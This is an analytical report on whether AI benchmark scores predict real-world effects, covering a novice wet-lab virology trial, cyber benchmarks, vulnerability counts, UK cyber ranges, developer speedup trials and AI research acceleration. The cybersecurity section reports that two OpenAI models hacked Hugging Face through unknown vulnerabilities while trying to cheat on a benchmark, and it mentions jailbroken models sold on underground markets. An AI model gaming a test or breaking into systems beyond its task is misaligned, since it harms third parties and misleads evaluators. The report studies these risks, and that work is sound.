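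People with models also got further through the tasks. The share of people who reached a step was higher with models than without for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than the count suggests. An analysis added after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one.

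Most forecasters had expected much higher completion rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

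### Relative and absolute uplift

A model can multiply a novice's chance of success several times and still leave it very small. Suppose a project has eight required steps and a novice has an independent 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all eight is 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, which is 4.3 times as high.

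If the model instead raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90%, the overall chance rises from 17% to 43%. The relative uplift is smaller, at about 2.6 times, but the absolute uplift is 26 percentage points instead of 1.3. The same ten-point improvement at each step adds far more successes when novices are already fairly competent.

Which figure matters more depends on the question. The relative figure is the factor by which the model multiplies the danger from a given group of attackers. The absolute figure, multiplied by the number of attempts, gives the expected number of additional successes. In the first example, 1,000 attempts would produce about 17 successes instead of 4. Ten attempts would probably produce none, with or without the model, because the expected number would rise only from 0.04 to 0.17. Even that increase could matter a great deal if the attack could kill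 very many people.

The example assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely, but the trial suggests that it does. Multiplying the internet group's success rates on the three core tasks gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three. For the group with models, the same calculation gives 2.0%, but 5.2% completed all three. Success was concentrated in the same few people, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Real attackers would also vary, so a few could have much better chances than a low average suggests.

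### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used models from about the same time, so newer models can't be the reason Zhang found so much more uplift. Refusals probably aren't the reason either, because the laboratory trial was run with the safety classifiers off, and 89.6% of Zhang's participants with access to models reported little difficulty getting information despite the safeguards.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhang's 4.16 is an odds ratio for answering questions, while the trial's main result concerns completing a chain of tasks. On cell culture, where models seemed to help most, the success rates of 69% with models and 55% without give an odds ratio of about 1.8. This is still less than half of Zhang's ratio, although the trial's wide interval leaves the true size of the effect uncertain.

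Participants also encountered the problems in different forms. In Zhang's study, a novice could paste in a question that experts had written, with the right technical terms and the relevant details. In the laboratory, novices had to describe their own problems, and they may not have recognized a wrong answer or known what to ask next. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping them, while those without models became more confident that models would have helped.

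Zhang's participants may also have been better at using models, since some had experience in prompting or evaluating them. In the trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was wrong. But neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture, so it isn't clear that encouraging participants to use the models more would have changed the result.

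The internet was probably more useful in the laboratory than on the question sets, which left models less room to improve on it in laboratory work. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show a novice how to do something by hand, but it is much less useful for answering a difficult virology question.

### What the null result leaves open

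Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, ahead of the internet group's 6.6%. The researchers chose the trial's size assuming that models would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 450 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

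The trial is good evidence against a large increase in the share of novices who succeed, but poor evidence about whether a very small chance of success has doubled. The 95% interval for the main result excludes an increase of more than 6.9 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the increase of about 15 points that the median forecasts implied. In relative terms, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The trial could easily have missed the effect in the eight-step example, where 77 people would be expected to produce 0.3 successes without models and 1.3 with them.

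The eight-week time limit could also have hidden some uplift. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home, while a determined attacker could work for much longer. Half of those with models had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. A longer trial might have let the model group turn this lead into more completed projects, or it might have let the internet group catch up.

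In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and the virus was simpler to make than influenza. Participants also did each task separately and didn't have to combine the results. A participant who succeeded would therefore still have been some way from being able to make a dangerous virus independently.

The trial also can't show how much models help people who already have laboratory skills. A trained biologist can catch bad advice and ask more precise questions, but has less to learn from a model about basic techniques. Uplift for experts could therefore be larger or smaller than for novices, so a novice trial is only indirect evidence for thresholds that concern well-resourced teams, such as Anthropic's CB-2. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit expert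 teams and to define success in original research.

### Hands-on skill and wrong advice

The usual explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, which reading the entire internet can't replace. If so, text-based tests overstate the risk because they leave out the hardest part of the work. There is some evidence of this among professionals too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

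The trial's results on individual tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet models seemed to help most with this task. More than half of the internet group also succeeded at it, far more than the researchers had expected. Models seemed to help least with molecular cloning, which includes a planning stage that people can do entirely on a computer.

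*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined this planning stage using the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method, so only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The original records had suggested that 56 chose the right materials, but many of them had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

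If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. The 32% estimate is probably too high, because people who plan well may also be better at laboratory work. Still, correct advice alone could have made a noticeable difference to this task. Wrong advice explains part of the null result, but hands-on skill also matters, since more than half of those with a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better.

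### When a trial is out of date

The null result therefore may not hold for current models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was about 15 points ahead of o3 on the ECI. With only one large trial, nobody can yet estimate how that difference would affect laboratory success. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

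A null result, like a failure on a benchmark, goes out of date sooner than a positive one. The internet group's success rate should stay useful for longer because it gives future trials a baseline. Before this trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices could do such work without AI.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. That is roughly double the risk for a fivefold uplift in the laboratory, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than laboratory skill. These are judgments, and the same people had recently overestimated the effect of models by a wide margin.

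METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, while developers continue to run the benchmarks on every new model. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, while its $1.9 million cost was between the estimated costs of creating the VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Under METR's plan, some models would also be in use for months before a trial showed whether their safeguards were strong enough, so the plan doesn't suit models that people can download.

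## Cybersecurity: benchmark gains and effects in the field

In cybersecurity, evidence about real-world effects comes mostly from public records of software flaws and reports of attacks. These sources cover real events on a large scale, but unlike in the biology trial, nobody assigned models at random, so it is harder to tell what caused a change.

A 2026 dispute over Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the problem. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

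### How the Cyber ECI is built

A domain-specific ECI usually reuses benchmark values from the general fit. This doesn't work for hacking because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI runs a separate joint fit on the general benchmarks plus 34 cybersecurity ones. The fit uses models with scores on both kinds of benchmarks to place the added ones on the common scale. The rest of the calculation is the same as for other fields.

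The separate fit means a model can have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, as the early version of Mythos Preview does. It also makes small gaps between a model's two values hard to interpret, because the published general values come from the Bayesian fit and the cyber values from the older least-squares method, and the cyber values may lag behind updates to the general index.

The evidence is also less varied than the number 34 suggests. Epoch AI describes about fifteen sources of scores, and the total comes to 34 if each of OpenAI's 15 internal simulated networks counts as a benchmark. Each of those networks is scored only as pass or fail. The results come from OpenAI's own reports, so they can affect the estimates for OpenAI's models much more than those for Anthropic's.

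### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The calculation amounts to

months ahead = (model's Cyber ECI − trend value at its release) / monthly rise in the trend

Stretching the scale would multiply the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary size of an ECI point. If the trend rose by 14 points a year, as the general index has recently, 7 months would correspond to about 8 points. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that would raise an expected score from 50% to 69%.

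Both intervals exclude zero, so there is fairly good evidence that each model was ahead of trend. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain, and the two intervals overlap. As with virology scores, being ahead of trend doesn't by itself show that a model is especially strong in cybersecurity.

People disagreed about the model mainly because some were judging the weaker early version and others were comparing the models on nearly saturated tests. For example, if two models are 20 and 28 points above the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, their expected scores are 98.2% and 99.6%, a difference of about half a task on Cybench's 40 tasks. Mythos Preview's lead showed mainly on newer or harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

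According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, or the model may have seen material about the older ones in training. In either case, the perfect score greatly overstated how well the model would do on recent vulnerabilities.

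### Exploiting known flaws and finding new ones

To use a new software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then develop an exploit, which is a way of using the flaw to achieve something. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had improved at both, but the benchmarks mostly measure exploit development. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyberGym all give the model a description of the flaw. In some others, such as SCONE-Bench, the model also has to find the flaw. But Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

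The closest test was a private one from Anthropic that combines finding flaws with exploiting them. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Claude Mythos 5. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is moderate, and crashing a program is only the first stage of exploiting it.

Finding flaws is harder to test because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. If a model finds five, that could be all of them or only a tenth. Test designers can use old flaws that are already public, but then the model's training data may include them.

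*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results from FrontierCyber, a later test in which models search for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular sorts the challenges into four difficulty levels. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. The improvement is large at all three lower levels, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels may not match what models find difficult, and the zero on Elite may not mean that those challenges are far out of reach.

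### What the vulnerability counts show

Organizations record publicly disclosed security flaws as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), usually with a severity rating. Epoch AI counted the CVEs rated high or critical at 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

The rise continued over the summer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the June count at around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest month before Mythos Preview. In a later analysis of the same organizations, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 in June, just over three times the previous high, and about 2,500 in July, about five times that high. The June multiple fell because revisions to the records had raised the previous high from about 440 to 490.

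Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also includes totals for all reporting organizations. The table adds the high and critical counts and compares the sum with the 2025 monthly average.

| Month | High and critical CVEs | Change from 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | +79% |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | +57% |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | +99% |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | +232% |
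| September 2026 | 7,748 | +374% |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | +389% |

The number of published flaws was already well above average in March, before the announcement. Anthropic's partners were using the model by then, which may partly explain the high count. Flaws are also counted by publication date, so one found in April may not appear until summer. By autumn, organizations could choose from several other strong models, and the counts can't show which model found which flaw.

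Reporting habits also affect the counts. Linux began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024 and assigned them to thousands of bug fixes, which raised the totals without any change in how many flaws people were finding.

Many of Mythos Preview's findings remain unchecked. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws by May 22, and Anthropic estimated that 6,202 of them were high or critical severity, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that reviewers had examined 1,900 candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The reviewed candidates probably weren't a random sample, so the rate may be different for the rest. The total is about 20,900 flaws if 90.8% of all the candidates are real, and about 12,300 if only half of the unreviewed ones are. The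 number of serious flaws is less certain because the model's severity ratings proved unreliable under review.

### Spending and the curl result

Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI started a similar program, so the spike in reports could come from a better model, a much larger search, or both. According to TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds*, critics credited the computing power and the way people organized the work rather than anything unique about the model's reasoning.

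Earlier models were already finding many flaws. According to the security company Intel 471, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 in open-source software. In two weeks with Mozilla in February, the model identified 112 issues in the Firefox browser, 14 of them high-severity. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. That is weaker evidence, because recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a whole program.

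The strongest evidence for the skeptics comes from curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems had already found everything else Mythos Preview would have found. But if curl had almost no flaws left, even a much better model would have found very little, so the result is consistent with either a small or a large improvement.

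Anthropic's partners were more positive. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Neither company is neutral, since Anthropic gave its partners free credits.

Epoch AI concludes that the clearest practical gain may be in the accuracy of vulnerability reports. If each report takes two hours to check and 20% of reports describe real flaws, a team spends ten hours checking per real flaw. If 90% do, it spends just over two hours. A model could therefore make a security team far more productive even if it can't find any flaw that its predecessor would have missed.

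### Separating the model from the budget

The counts compare an older model on a small budget with a newer one on a large budget. Telling the two effects apart also requires results for the older model on the large budget and the newer one on the small budget. In this hypothetical example, the numbers are confirmed flaws found in the same software:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
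| Older model | 100 | 300 |
| Newer model | 130 | 390 |

The field data would show only the rise from 100 to 390, or 3.9 times. The full table shows that the larger budget triples the number of flaws found and the newer model adds 30%. If the 130 and the 300 were swapped, the field data would be the same, but the newer model would account for most of the rise.

A fair test would give both models identical copies of the software. If one model searched first and the maintainers fixed what it found, the second would have less to find, which is part of the problem with curl. Both models would need the same tools and amount of human checking, and the reviewers shouldn't know which model produced each report. Testing several budgets would also help, because a better model might be ahead only on long searches. Practical comparisons are fairest at equal spending, since a newer model may cost more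 per token.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for Mythos Preview. The spike is good evidence that AI-assisted searching at scale finds many more flaws, but without such a test it can't show how much of the increase came from this model.

### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, which it calls a cyber range. The model has to connect many steps over a long period without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human would take about 20 hours to complete it.

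In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the early version of the model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It was the first model to finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second, and that AISI saw this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family. AISI later tested the stronger April version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives most of the results in this table, which count complete solutions:

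| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The skeptics' claim of a tie therefore fits the early version well. With only ten attempts per model, the April version's lead on either network could also be luck. If two equally good models solved nine of 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen more than a third of the time. Epoch AI had already used results from these networks in the Cyber ECI, so they aren't fully independent support for it.

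Both networks lacked active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI responded with a series of harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

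Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were below 78%, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time. But a test that one model always fails and the next always passes doesn't show how far apart the two are. Time and cost are more informative. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

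Constantin reports that AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical, the higher of its two thresholds. Under OpenAI's definition for cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this directly, which is unusual for a benchmark.

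The test network is still an easier target than a well-defended company. Zorz lists AISI's caveats, including that the network had automated protection but nobody responding to incidents, and that one Windows security feature was off. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. However, the models could do better with larger budgets or human guidance, and AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

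### Time horizons for cyber tasks

AISI also estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate from a set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks.

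Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend, but AISI couldn't measure by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Only about a third of the tasks have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates.

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit also keeps results comparable over time, which helps in estimating the pace of progress, but it makes the horizons a poor guide to what an attacker could do now. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the limit, at a price many criminals could easily afford.

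### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Reported flaws rose for months without a visible rise in attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. British officials still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation on November 3, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

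Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had apparently begun before officials could see it clearly, so a month or two without reported harm is weak evidence that a new capability is harmless. The reports don't give the size of the rise, and some of it could be due to investigators getting better at recognizing such attacks.

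*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined automated hacking frameworks with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they were easy to detect, and basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

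Automation can let an attacker do much more damage without becoming more skilled. Suppose a human team attacks 50 organizations a month and breaks into 4% of them, or two. An automated system that attacks 5,000 a month and breaks into only 1% gets into 50. Its success rate is lower than the human team's, but it causes 25 times as many break-ins, an increase that a benchmark of difficult exploits would not measure.

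### Judging hazard from the best model's score

Mythos Preview had the best score in April, but few people could use it. The autumn attackers used what was cheap and available. The best model's score is therefore more useful as a warning of what attackers may have later. The delay depends on how quickly open models catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis that found open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten.

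If that lag held for Mythos Preview, open models would have matched its April abilities between August and November. The timing fits the rise in attacks but doesn't show that open models caused it. AISI also cautioned that it can't predict from this finding whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Developers can also slow the spread of these abilities, as Moonshot tried to do by removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

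Restricting access doesn't fully prevent misuse of the stronger closed models either. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell AI-powered hacking services and jailbroken models, whose safeguards have been bypassed. A hazard assessment should therefore give at least two scores, one for the best model with its safeguards off and one for the best model that anyone can download. The first is more relevant to hardened targets and future attacks, and the second to ordinary organizations with old, unpatched weaknesses. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organizations that progress in the leading models changes their risk.

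The best models can also cause harm even when no attacker is using them. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Epoch AI notes that the models used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a model that fails a demanding test can still be harmful, especially when it works with a stronger one.

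## Software and AI research: benchmark gains and the pace of work

In software, unlike cybersecurity, researchers have run randomized trials with working professionals, which provide direct evidence about whether AI makes developers faster. The trials haven't kept up with the benchmarks, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

### Trials with experienced developers

From February to June 2025, METR had 16 developers from major open-source projects pick 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. This was surprising at the time, but the result applies to the tools of early 2025 and is poor evidence about current ones.

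A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The results that METR (2026) published in February suggest a speedup:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

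An 18% cut in time means working 1.22 times as fast. But both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't rule out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers kept some of the work best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

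Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If the developer withholds half of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be about 16%, and if the developer withholds all 40, it will be 5%. Randomization can't correct this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

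Task times were also harder to record than in the first trial. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it wasn't clear how many hours a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers could partly tell where AI would help, which supports METR's concern about missing tasks. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is probably too high.

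In its progress report from the same month, METR wrote that recent models "cause material acceleration". In the fuller update, however, it calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the increase. METR bases its belief in a speedup partly on conversations with participants, though its first trial showed that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. It is considering several other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks, or assigning each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it.

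### When code passes the tests but isn't usable

Coding benchmarks usually score a solution by running automatic tests on it, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a comparison of the two standards, in which agents' code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

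This can make a model with a good benchmark score slow people down. Take a task that a developer can do by hand in 60 minutes. Prompting a model and checking its answer takes 10 minutes, and the developer starts over if the answer is no good. If *p* is the chance that the answer is usable, the expected time is

time with AI = 10 + (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes

If 60% of answers pass the automatic tests and all of those are usable, the expected time falls to 34 minutes. If only 10% of all answers are usable, it rises to 64 minutes, and the developer would be faster without the model. The break-even point is one usable answer in six. In practice, developers can often repair a bad answer instead of starting over, which makes the model more useful than in this calculation.

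Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

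A model can average 65% even if less than 65% of its work is ready to use. If a report has to meet ten requirements and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently, only 35% of its reports meet all ten. Hong and colleagues also give reasons why benchmark scores are higher than the share of work that is usable. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

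### Anthropic's internal index

The question for AI research is whether AI helps developers improve their models faster. Anthropic tracks its models' improvement with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. The AECI matters more than most company metrics because it provides much of the public evidence that AI research has accelerated.

AECI values can't be compared with public ECI values, even for the same model. Anthropic fits its index separately and includes its own benchmarks, so the estimated benchmark difficulties and slopes differ. Even if the anchor models had identical scores on both indexes, a model well above them could be 10 points ahead on one index and 20 on the other. The internal benchmarks may also concentrate on work that Anthropic trains its models to do.

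In November, the LessWrong user dprkay cited a recent AECI trend of 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the public index. A point may represent a different amount of improvement on each index, so these figures don't show that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as the industry.

Comparing Anthropic's current pace with its past pace avoids this problem, because both slopes are in the same units:

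acceleration = points gained per year after the chosen date / points gained per year before it

The result depends on the date. The table below shows two invented indexes that both start at 100 and gain one point a month for 18 months. One then gains two points a month for a year, while the other gains 12 points over six months and then returns to one point a month. For simplicity, the slopes are calculated from the first and last values in each period.

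| Date chosen | Ratio with a lasting acceleration | Ratio with a one-time jump |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Month 18 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Month 24 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The same data can look like a 50% acceleration or a 20% slowdown, depending on the date chosen for the break. An analyst who tries several dates and keeps the best fit will also tend to find a break in data that has none. It is safer to choose the date for a reason unrelated to the scores, or to report the ratio for every plausible date.

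The real ratio has also moved a lot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it rose from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a later card, and to 1.9 once METR included unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) He thinks someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have seen a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in pace.

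dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and the jump might simply reflect a larger model. There are few data points, and some of them probably come from different stages of training the same model, so the chart can't settle the matter.

Lewis's objection to capability scales also applies here. The ratio of two slopes is a valid measure of acceleration only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. If a point near the top represented half as much improvement as a point lower down, a ratio of 1.9 would mean no acceleration.

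### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better evidence than the public chart. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

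METR estimated that progress on the AECI since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

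METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It based this judgment partly on evidence that the public can't see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains in its opening note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

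METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.7, not 2.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a doubling requires an enormous increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has several steps:

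- Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If methods accounted for 60% of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total (160/60). Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
- Better methods require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the company can't run more experiments, the work has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
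- Progress uses up the easier ideas, so after several months at the faster pace the required speedup is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close to the formula's estimate. Both numbers are shaky, since the formula is very simple and people are bad at estimating their own speedups. METR's developer trial found a far smaller speedup. If researchers worked 1.22 times as fast, like the trial's returning developers, the same formula (without the last step) implies that methods would improve 1.1 times as fast and total progress would be only about 6% faster. The trial used the models of late 2025 and probably missed the tasks where AI helps most, but these limitations would have to explain a very large difference.

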